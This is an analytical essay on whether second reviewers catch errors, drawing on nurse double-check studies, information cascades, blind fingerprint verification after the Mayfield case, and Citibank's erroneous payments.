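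Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2022) argue in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains* that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable because they relied mainly on laboratory experiments. Outside the laboratory, they say, people often work harder in groups. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed one of the larger data sets, which covers 302,576 swims in individual and relay races. But relay races are a poor guide to how a second checker will behave, because a relay team needs every swimmer and can time each one, whereas a second checker is usually dispensable and nobody can see how carefully he reads.

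It is still unclear whether experienced professionals loaf as much as students. Nurses and engineers may loaf less because, unlike students in a laboratory, they can lose their licences and know that a missed error can kill someone. But they also have years, rather than an hour, to learn that their colleagues rarely make mistakes. They are probably also better at the task, so a smaller drop in effort would cancel the benefit of pairing them. Linda Onnasch, who worked with Cymek on a laboratory study of people working with a robot, expects the loss of motivation to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*. Cymek said that researchers needed to test skilled workers in their workplaces to find out how big the problem is.

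### The 2023 review

Watson and Sides point out in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them. For *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched six databases for quantitative studies from any industry except healthcare and found only nine. Two were on aviation, three were on chemical manufacturing, and four were psychological studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the studies.

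This is good evidence against assuming that a second checker brings the full gain predicted by the formula for independent reviewers, but much weaker evidence that there is no gain at all. McMullan and colleagues rated most of the studies as only fair in quality. The nine studies also seem to overlap heavily with the flight simulations and chemical-plant experiments, so the review adds little independent support to them. Cymek's 2024 experiments came too late to be included.

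Small studies can also easily miss a gain that would matter in a hospital or a nuclear plant. If one person catches 80% of errors and loafing lowers each partner's rate by a quarter, to 60%, a pair whose misses are independent still catches 84%, so a fifth fewer errors get through. Researchers would need to test individuals and pairs on about 1,400 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each of Skitka's crews had twelve opportunities for error, and the automation in the 2016 experiment made no errors.

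## What do double checks catch in hospitals?

The 2023 review left out healthcare, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors on a ward. Johanna Westbrook, who directs a research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, has led two large studies of double checking, one on real wards and one with planted errors.

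### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a doctor prescribes a liquid medicine at 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The first nurse works out that the child needs 180 mg and draws up 7.5 ml from a bottle that contains 24 mg per ml. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription herself, does her own calculation and only then looks at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says "180 milligrams, seven and a half mils, OK?" If the first nurse has misread the child's weight, the second nurse hears the wrong dose before she starts checking.

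The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American body that collects reports of drug errors, recommends only independent double checks. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* (2019) separates errors that start with one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from those with an outside cause, such as a badly designed label. A second nurse will rarely make the same slip, but she can misread the same label even if she checks it independently.

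Some checks can't be fully independent. A nurse can recount tablets without knowing her colleague's count, but to compare a label with a prescription she must read one of them first, and she then expects the other to match. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, point this out and suggest ways to weaken the expectation, such as reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. They also distinguish comparing from judging whether a prescription makes sense for the patient. A nurse can compare two labels mechanically, but she needs her own knowledge to recognise that the dose on both is dangerous.

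*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required them for children's medicines. Although 63% said that the check must be independent, only 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

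Hospitals also double-check controlled drugs to deter theft, and a primed check may be good enough for that.

### Mandatory and chosen checks on the ward

For a study published in 2021, Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in a Sydney hospital in 2016. Observers noted how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know how it had been checked compared what the child received with the medical record. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the nurses did one for only 36 (1.0%). They did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

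The hospital had told nurses not to share details before or during the check and had given them a flow chart, so a vague policy can't explain this. They called in a second nurse, as the rule required, but shared details with her even though withholding them was supposed to make her check useful.

Where double checks were mandatory, the reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These rates are high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is good evidence against a large benefit from primed checks, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, because the team had only 231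 doses without a full double check for comparison. There were only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independence helps.

Nurses could choose whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, mostly of less dangerous medicines. They double-checked 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest (confidence interval 5% to 46% lower). Almost all of these checks were primed too, so independence can't explain the lower odds.

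Selection may explain why nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check. They chose to more often in the evening and when they were not multitasking, so they may have been less rushed, and an unhurried nurse probably makes fewer errors with or without a colleague. The team adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other factors, but not for how careful or worried a nurse was. Worry would bias the comparison the other way, because if nurses ask for help with the doses they find difficult, chosen checks should look less effective than they are.

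The check itself may also be more effective when a nurse chooses it. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, perhaps because they were unsure of something, and a colleague who hears a real question has a reason to think about the answer. The largest difference was in dose errors, which occurred in 17 per 100 doses with a chosen check and 29 without. But the confidence intervals for mandatory and chosen checks overlap so much that chance could easily explain the whole difference between them.

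Each double check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nursing hours a day.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Nurses on the ward almost never check independently, so Westbrook's team had them do it in a simulation, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026. The team recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in pairs across 41 two-hour sessions. Every pair prepared and gave some sets of medicines with a single check and others with an independent double check, in random order. The researchers planted errors, giving the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

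A single nurse caught 66.3% of the errors and two nurses caught 77.7%. According to the trial's summary, the detection rate was 11% higher after adjustment. The improvement looks larger when measured by the share of errors missed, which fell from 33.7% to 22.3%, a cut of about a third. The double check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

The result varied greatly with experience. The table also shows what two nurses would have caught if each had caught as many errors as a nurse checking alone and their misses had been independent.

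| | One nurse | Two nurses, calculated | Two nurses, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 89% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 93% | 67.0% |

Double-checking more than halved the errors that experienced nurses let through, which is most of the gain the formula predicts. Early-career nurses showed no gain, but their fall from 73.0% to 67.0% was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that double-checking made them worse. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval would put them at about 81%, well below the predicted 93%. Judging from the published intervals, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred trials. However, this was a secondary analysis, and another trial should repeat it before anyone bases a staffing policy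 on it.

Social loafing explains part of the gap between 89% and 77.7%. The researchers compared nurses' performance when checking alone with their performance as the first of two checkers, when they knew a colleague would follow. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". This must refer to each nurse's own performance, because the two nurses together caught more than one nurse alone. A 10% drop takes one nurse from 66% to about 60%, and two independent nurses at 60% would catch 84%. So if the second nurse relaxed as much as the first, loafing explains about 5 of the 11 percentage points.

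The other 6 points imply that the nurses tended to miss the same errors. The correlation is about 0.25, between the levels that the nuclear handbook calls moderate and high dependence. That is a lot of overlap for nurses told to work separately. Some planted errors were presumably harder to spot than others, and both nurses had the same prescription, the same packaging and similar training.

Among early-career nurses the loafing was much worse. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers, which means first checkers caught roughly 58%. The pair together caught 67%, so the second nurse caught only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed (9 of every 42). If both nurses had slackened to 58% but worked independently, they would have caught 82% between them. Something else must have gone wrong with the second check, but the published summary doesn't establish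 what.

A smaller simulation in a British children's hospital had a better result. The 21 nurses caught 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) when working alone and 37 of 42 (88%) when working in pairs, almost exactly the rate expected if the two nurses in a pair caught problems independently. Because the pairs were tested on only 42 problems, their true rate could have been anywhere from about 75% to 95%, a range that includes the result of the larger trial.

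Both simulations probably overstate how well nurses catch errors in practice. Someone who meets a planted error every few minutes has good reason to stay alert, whereas a nurse on a ward may do dozens of checks without finding an error.

### Why the second nurse adds so little

Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, reviewed 991 reports of drug errors at a hospital in northern England and interviewed 40 of its health professionals. Errors had got past double checks, but in its responses the hospital did not appear to look into how the checking had failed. The interviews produced four explanations: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic checking and lack of time.

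Reduced responsibility is the same diffusion of responsibility that laboratory experiments on loafing found. Automatic checking doesn't depend on having a second checker, since a nurse who checked the same drug alone every day would also become less attentive. Lack of time makes it attractive to use a primed check, in which the second checker is told the expected answer, because confirming an answer is quicker than working one out.

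Deference is the most damaging of the four, because it can let through an error that somebody has already noticed. On a ward, the nurse who notices the error must also speak up and persuade her colleague. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation in which some nurses voiced a suspicion and the second nurse wrongly reassured them. If that happens often enough, a junior nurse is safer checking alone, which may have helped hold back the early-career nurses in Westbrook's trial.

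*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten double checks and how to change that. The obstacles were mostly practical: interruptions, no second nurse nearby, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, and a belief that the particular dose was safe. The usual remedy is more training. Continuing feedback, barcode-based audits, and training combined with visual reminders all raised adherence, but only four of the studies tested a remedy. Researchers also often measure adherence by whether someone recorded a second check. The Sydney hospital did very well on that measure, which doesn't show how well the check was done.

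### The case for selective double checks

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every quantitative study of double-checking in hospitals and found 13, of which they rated three as good. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link and one measured only adherence. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that checks by two nurses were better than checks by one.

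Within weeks, ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objected that weak studies of badly done checks don't show that well-done checks are ineffective. Most of the studies did not report whether the checks were independent, and more than half covered all kinds of medicine. ISMP recommends double checks only for a few tasks and drugs where an error could be catastrophic, and advises against requiring them for all children or even for all high-risk drugs. It reasons that a nurse might do two double checks a shift properly but will not have time to do twenty that way.

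This is a fair reply to the review, and the 2026 trial has since strengthened it by showing that independent checks can catch more errors. But ISMP overstates the evidence when it says that all seven studies comparing double with single checks found fewer errors with double checks. Koyama and colleagues describe one of the seven, from rural American hospitals, in which 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, against 16 of 23 with a single check. These numbers are too small to show that double checks do harm, but they don't support double checks either.

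ISMP also says that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors. Both studies behind that figure were of medicine dispensing, where pharmacy staff check finished prescriptions or stocked carts. Bedside nurses did far worse in some of the other studies ISMP lists. In one, a second nurse using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identity. Telling the checker exactly what to look at may help more than adding a checker.

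In a trial by Douglass and colleagues, 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses cared for a simulated patient, with two planted errors. A wrong dose was noticed by 9% of the single-check group and 33% of the double-check group, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a trial. A wrong vial was noticed by 54% of the single-check group and 100% of the double-check group. Koyama and colleagues counted the trial as showing no significant association, while ISMP cites it in support of double checks. ISMP is right about the vial, because a gap that large between two groups of about 20 pairs is very unlikely to be due to chance.

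It is less clear whether the second nurse caused the gap. The double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the rule is. Two independent nurses who each spotted 54% of wrong vials would together spot 79%. The double-check group spotted all of them, which suggests that something besides the second nurse helped. Pfeiffer and colleagues offer a reason why the wrong dose was so much harder to catch than the wrong vial. A nurse could find the wrong vial by comparing it with the order, but to find the wrong dose she had to question the order itself, and people who are busy comparing seem to find it hard to switch to critical thinking.

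The best test of ISMP's selective policy would compare double and single checks for high-risk drugs alone. One American children's intensive care unit provided a similar comparison when it stopped requiring double checks for these drugs. Over 40 months and 37,968 doses, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. But staff report only a small fraction of drug errors and cannot report those they don't notice, so the unit could have missed a moderate rise in errors.

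An older randomised trial from Australia suggests that double checking may have only a small benefit for routine medicines. The trial covered 129,234 doses of tablets, inhalers and creams on wards for elderly patients. Koyama and colleagues report that it found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The trial relied on charts and incident reports to count errors, so it probably missed most of them. Taken at face value, these figures mean the second nurse prevented one recorded error in about 1,160 doses.

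### Replacing the second nurse

Australia and England are now preparing to drop many routine double checks. In a $5 million programme, ten Australian hospitals will replace them with a more rigorous single check for children's medicines, which could free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year, according to Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*. The university justifies the change by saying that double-checking does not improve error detection. That fits the primed checks nurses do on wards, but in Westbrook's own trial independent checks did improve detection. Her stronger argument is that the nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they could not do independent checks on a busy ward.

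The English project is more cautious. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to try single checks in six clinical services at three hospital trusts, excluding cancer wards. Newly qualified and agency nurses can use a "supported single check", in which a nurse prepares the medicine alone but asks a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation. This is close to the chosen checks in Sydney. Researchers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change instead of relying on reported errors. The study has no randomised comparison group and is meant to find out whether a full trial is feasible.

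## Should the second reviewer see the first one's verdict?

An earlier approval can weaken the next review in two ways. The reviewer may put in less effort because a colleague has already done the work. Or she may work just as hard, but her judgement shifts towards the verdict she has seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A nurse who hears "180 milligrams, OK?" in a primed check could be affected in both ways.

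Individual feedback stopped the loafing in Cymek's experiments, but it probably does less against anchoring, because an anchored reviewer already believes she is judging for herself. The surest remedy for anchoring is to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded her own.

### Information cascades

Even a diligent and perfectly rational reviewer can overrule her own doubts, a result known as an information cascade. Economists described how this happens in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

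Suppose a bank asks a series of reviewers whether a suspicious loan application is genuine, and half of such applications are fraudulent. Each reviewer reads the file and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Reviewers see the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own impression.

The first two reviewers think the application is genuine and approve it. The third thinks it is fraudulent. Each impression that it is genuine multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3, and her impression of fraud multiplies them by 3/7. The odds come to 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a 70% chance that the application is genuine, so she approves it despite her doubt. The fourth reviewer can work out that she would have approved it whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her approval. He has the same two informative verdicts as she had, so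 he also approves it whatever he thinks. Ten approvals may therefore reflect the opinions of only two people.

For 9% of fraudulent applications, the first two reviewers both wrongly approve. When they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process in effect starts again. In a long sequence, about 16% of fraudulent applications reach a point after which every reviewer approves them, and adding more reviewers does not lower that figure. If 15 reviewers judged the applications without seeing each other's verdicts and the majority decided, they would approve only 5% of the fraudulent ones.

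The example assumes that wrongly approving an application costs no more than wrongly rejecting one. If wrongly approving one costs much more and any reviewer can block an application, the third reviewer should object, because she still sees a 30% chance of fraud. Reviewers can also break a cascade by sharing their reasons. The third reviewer might then notice that both of her colleagues had relied on the same forged payslip.

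People also follow others less readily than the theory predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 laboratory experiments on cascades and found that participants often stuck to their own evidence when following others would have earned them more. Outside the laboratory, though, a reviewer may defer to an earlier signer because of that person's rank, so it matters whether a ministry's senior or junior officials sign first.

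### Experiments on blind and open review

In a field experiment released in 2019, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues separated the influence of other reviewers' scores from any effect on a reviewer's effort. They asked 277 faculty members at American medical schools to score early-stage research proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could then change their own. The reviewers had already done the work, so seeing the scores could not have made them do it less carefully.

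Reviewers changed their scores in response to other scores that the researchers had made up. This was reasonable, since they believed the scores came from fellow experts. But women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers did so 24% less often than others. In open review, the outcome can therefore depend on who gives way most readily, even if that person is right. Reviewers also seldom raised a very low score, so a harsh first opinion may be harder to correct than a generous one.

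In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 laboratory inspection experiment, second checkers who saw the first verdict reduced their effort, but the pair still did better than one person. Blind inspectors in Cymek's mammogram experiments did not reduce their effort. A second check by someone who has seen the first verdict can therefore be better than no second check, even if a blind one would be more thorough.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people look for misrouted trains for 32 minutes. Participants who checked independently of their partner identified the trains more accurately than those who checked together. Both groups did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, much as nurses noticed a wrong vial more often than a wrong dose. Interruptions made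 no detectable difference.

This supports independent checking, but checking together differs from open sequential review, where the first reviewer judges alone. Partners who work side by side can influence each other before either reaches a verdict. Everyone also worked in a pair, so the study does not show whether the collaborating pairs did better than one person would have.

Two reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts usually raise more false alarms than one if either can block an item, but there are other ways to combine their judgements. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 16 people with no security experience saw images of nine objects for half a second each and decided whether to call the image back. When the researchers combined the estimates of two people who had worked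 separately, they detected more of the rare targets and wrongly flagged fewer harmless items. Letting either person block an item cannot reduce false alarms, so the improvement must have come from weighing the two estimates together.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of fingerprints from the investigation to the FBI. Eight days after the attack, the FBI's laboratory declared that one of the prints on the bag belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents arrested him on 6 May and held him for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud.

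*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) examined how several experienced people confirmed the same mistake. The table follows the review's chronology.

| Person | What he did | What he already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, fingerprint supervisor | Declared the match | A computer search had ranked this candidate fourth of 20 |
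| Michael Wieners, a unit chief | Told Green that the comparison looked good, and later agreed with the finding | Green's opinion, and later Massey's too |
| John Massey, retired examiner with 35 years' experience | Formally verified the match | A colleague had declared a match |
| Two other examiners | Looked informally, noticed differences, but did not have time to finish | Green's conclusion, in at least one case |
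| Another unit chief | Checked the format of the report | The verified result |
| Kenneth Moses, expert appointed by the court | Testified that the print was Mayfield's | The FBI's conclusion |

Only Green gave a full verdict without knowing that someone else had already found a match. Wieners told the Inspector General that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review. At the time, he had only reviewed their results and concurred, without doing a complete examination. Moses later recalled that when he found eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

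An international panel of fingerprint experts, asked by the FBI to explain the error, concluded that knowledge of Green's verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General, however, found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey had waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints and did not depend on Green for work or promotion. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, so nobody could establish how he had reached his conclusion.

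The Inspector General also gave weight to Moses's agreement because a court-appointed expert had no reason to fear contradicting FBI colleagues. That reason supports only the claim that his motives were independent. His verdict was not statistically independent of the FBI's verdict, because he knew that verdict and was comparing the same two prints.

Blind verifiers might have made the same mistake. Green had searched a database of more than 47 million people, and such a search is designed to find the most similar prints. Ten of the 15 features he used to identify Mayfield were also broadly consistent with Daoud's finger. This resemblance could mislead any examiner, and hiding Green's verdict would not have removed it.

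The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. Those parts of the print from the bag were blurred or ambiguous, and the Inspector General concluded that the examiners had read into them details from Mayfield's clear print. Mayfield's print had therefore biased Green's own reading before Green's verdict could influence anyone else.

The upper left of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger. This gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that that part came from a separate touch. One of the informal examiners rejected the explanation and may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Nobody had asked him for a formal verdict, so his doubts did not stop the identification.

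The Spanish police reported on 13 April that their comparison had been negative. They disagreed with the FBI's verdict even though they knew it, so open review had worked. But the FBI laboratory did not re-examine the match until the Spanish police produced Daoud's prints in May. Hiding verdicts would not have fixed this part of the failure. The laboratory needed a rule requiring a new examiner to check the match after a serious disagreement.

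Disagreement inside the laboratory was very rare. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001, and his unit had completed thousands of identifications without a refused verification that he had to resolve. The first examiners may have been very careful, but the Inspector General also raised the possibility that verification was not an effective check.

### What blind verification catches

In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues estimated the benefit of blind verification by giving the same pairs of fingerprints to different examiners, who worked separately. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1% of cases and wrongly ruled out a true match in 7.5%. A second examiner would have caught all the false matches and most of the false exclusions. However, only five examiners made a false match, too few to show that blind verification would reliably catch a false match between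 prints as similar as those in the Mayfield case.

False exclusions were common enough for a better estimate. According to the team's follow-up, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a blind second examiner would have disagreed with 81% of them and confirmed the other 19%. If the examiners' errors had been independent, the second examiner would have confirmed only about 9%. So the correlation is roughly 0.1, which is between the nuclear handbook's low and moderate levels and well below the 0.25 for the nurses in Westbrook's trial.

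Much of the benefit of a second review comes from looking again, even if the same person does it. When examiners saw the same prints again months later, they did not repeat 70% of their own false exclusions. With a different examiner, the figure rises only to 81%. Part of that rise occurs because some examiners make far more of these errors than others, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be better at avoiding them than the examiner who made the error.

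In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested examiners on candidates from the FBI's current fingerprint database, the kind of comparison that misled Green. Examiners still made false matches in only about 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, but a laboratory that does many searches will eventually make one.

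*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a European study of real firearms cases that found the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's verdict. For example, if second examiners who know the verdict disagree with 2% of conclusions, those who do not know it would disagree with about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

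Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification worse than ineffective, because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They describe an examiner who wrongly matched two bullets in a 2023 proficiency test, and a colleague who knew his conclusion and verified it without further discussion. But the European study could not show that blind examiners were more accurate, because nobody knew the true answers in its cases. Some of the extra disagreements may have been the second examiner's mistakes. The study is strong evidence that a known verdict suppresses disagreement, but weaker evidence about how many errors a blind check would prevent.

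The FBI now uses blind verification where it considers the risk of error highest, mainly when a conclusion rests on a single print. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the procedure. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team, who receives unmarked photographs. The laboratory also sends verifiers prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, so they can't assume there is a match. Examiners said they could not guess the first verdict. Other identifications still go to a verifier who knows the first examiner's result.

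### The price of blind review

Blind review requires the second person to do the whole job again. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, cite an estimate that double reading a third of all examinations took up 20–25% of working hours in the institutions concerned. Keeping a review blind adds more work. The FBI considered mixing decoy prints into its verifications, but its staff found convincing ones difficult and slow to make.

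Two readings can also produce more false alarms. In one study of breast MRI that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, double reading raised the share of cancers detected from 80% to 91%, but it raised false alarms from 12 to 19 per 100 healthy women.

Reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts disagree more often, so an organisation must also pay for arbitration. The arbiter can study the disagreement, as often happens in breast screening, or give an opinion without knowing what the dispute is about. Geijer and Geijer describe a study of chest X-rays that used a blind third reading to settle disagreements. This method reduced errors by 37% and raised the cost of each error-free interpretation by 19%.

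Letting the two reviewers talk takes less work, but one may win through confidence or seniority alone. After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General warned that a dissenting verifier could be "talked into" agreement and suggested that new examiners start from scratch. The FBI kept discussion as the first step but requires blind verification of any identification that emerges from a dispute.

### The case for open review

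Open review can avoid much of this duplicated work. Suppose a report contains 20 errors and the first reviewer marks 12. A blind second reviewer who also catches 60%, independently of the first, will find about 7 of those again and only 5 new ones. If she could see the marks, she could skip the 12 known errors and spend her time on the difficult passages. She would find 6 of the remaining 8 errors if this raised her detection rate for them to 75%, but fewer than 4 if the marks made her relax and her rate fell to 45%.

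Seeing the first review helps the second reviewer if she can use it to decide where to look. With a list of marked errors, she can avoid searching for the same ones again, and a note such as "I couldn't verify the figures on page 9" directs her to what still needs checking. A bare approval offers no such guidance but still gives her a reason to relax. The argument for showing her the first review is therefore much stronger for an editor's marked-up draft than for a payment that arrives with only a colleague's approval.

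Open review also lets reviewers settle problems early. If the second reviewer doubts an assumption on page 2 of a financial forecast, she can ask about it before checking 40 pages of calculations that depend on it. Two blind reviewers might not discover until the end that they had used different assumptions.

Experts who see an earlier opinion do not always follow it. In one study reviewed by Geijer and Geijer, a second radiologist who had seen the first report on scans of abdominal and pelvic injuries disagreed with it in 30% of cases, although this changed the patient's care in only 2.3%. A second reviewer with more specialised knowledge can be especially useful. Geijer and Geijer found that specialists changed many reports, and suggested that giving the first reading to a specialist might be more efficient than having two readings. But the specialist's opinion often served as the correct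 answer in these studies, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

### Which tasks suit each kind of review

The evidence favours blind review for short judgements about ambiguous material, such as whether two fingerprints match or whether a scan shows a tumour. The second reviewer can work from a clean copy, the verdicts are easy to compare, and a mistake can be serious enough to justify doing the work twice. Drug calculations also suit blind review, because a nurse can easily redo one before she hears her colleague's answer.

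Open review makes more sense for long documents, for work in which each reviewer has different expertise, and for decisions that depend on understanding the first person's reasons. The evidence for this is thinner. Experiments show that open pairs can outperform one person, but most of these experiments involve simple inspection tasks. The savings on long documents are plausible but unproven.

Reviewers can also combine the two by working blind first and comparing findings afterwards. FBI examiners must now record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's prints. If they later notice something new, they mark it on a second photograph, which preserves their original reading. A payment checker could similarly type the account number from the supplier's file before the system shows what the maker entered.

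## How do wrong payments get past two or three approvers?

Some very large payment mistakes have got past two or three approvers, even though payments should be easier to check than fingerprints or drug doses. An amount or an account number is either right or wrong, and there is usually a document to compare it with.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 the bank meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent roughly $900 million, most of it Citibank's own money. Judge Jesse Furman reconstructed what happened in his 2021 trial judgment.

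Some lenders were swapping their share of the loan for a share in a new one. The easiest way to record this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as repaid and then set it up again for the remaining lenders. The bank would pay out the interest but keep the principal in an internal "wash account".

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. The maker, Arokia Raj, and the checker, Santhosh Ravi, worked in India for a contractor, Wipro. The final approver, Vincent Fratta, was a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware. To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to set three fields to the wash account: "front", "fund" and "principal". Raj set only "principal". All three men believed that was enough, although the bank's instructions for the software required all three fields.

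Ravi checked the entry and emailed Fratta that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and Fratta approved it. When Ravi released the payment, a warning appeared that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount. Ravi expected the interest to leave, so he clicked to continue.

All three men seem to have looked at the entry and found that it matched their idea of a correct one, so loafing doesn't explain this failure. Blind parallel review would not have helped, because if Ravi had filled in the form himself without seeing Raj's version, he would presumably have left out the same two fields. For this error, the correlation between the approvers' misses was effectively 1, so a fourth approver with the same training would have missed it too. Someone who had read the instructions might have stopped the payment, and so might someone who knew nothing about Flexcube, if the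 warning had shown $900 million when he was expecting $7.8 million.

The next morning, Raj reviewed the previous day's transactions and noticed that the principal had gone out. Even then, Fratta first told the bank's technology staff that the wash account feature was not working.

Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, because New York law lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if it had no notice of the mistake. According to Lincoln Daily News, the managers argued that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would err so badly, so Citibank's reputation for careful controls helped their case.

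The Second Circuit appeal court overturned the ruling 3–0 in September 2022. The judges blamed a "ministerial error" in operating a computer program and noted that the loan was not due for another three years (*Citibank v. Brigade*, 2022). The managers were also on "inquiry notice", meaning they knew enough to have a duty to ask (Loeb & Loeb, 2022). Citibank settled with all ten that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*). By then, banks that administer loans had begun adding contract clauses that require lenders to return mistaken payments.

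### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) describe how it happened in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*.

Citigroup's check for possible sanctions violations had blocked four small payments to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next morning. Ninety minutes after the credit was posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account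 balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee may have been no more careful than the first two, but was looking at balances, where $81 trillion was obviously absurd. The first two were working from a payment form on an unfamiliar screen, where a long row of zeros was normal. The third employee did not need to know about the 15 zeros to see the problem, and was not being asked to agree with two colleagues who had already approved the payment.

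Raj also discovered the Revlon mistake by looking at its result, even though he had made it himself. Checking results can therefore catch errors that come from misunderstanding a form, but it is less likely to catch small ones. A payment of $2,800 instead of $280 would barely have changed Citigroup's balances. Checking results also happens only after the money has moved. Citigroup had moved money between two of its own ledger accounts and could move it back, but the Revlon money had already reached the lenders.

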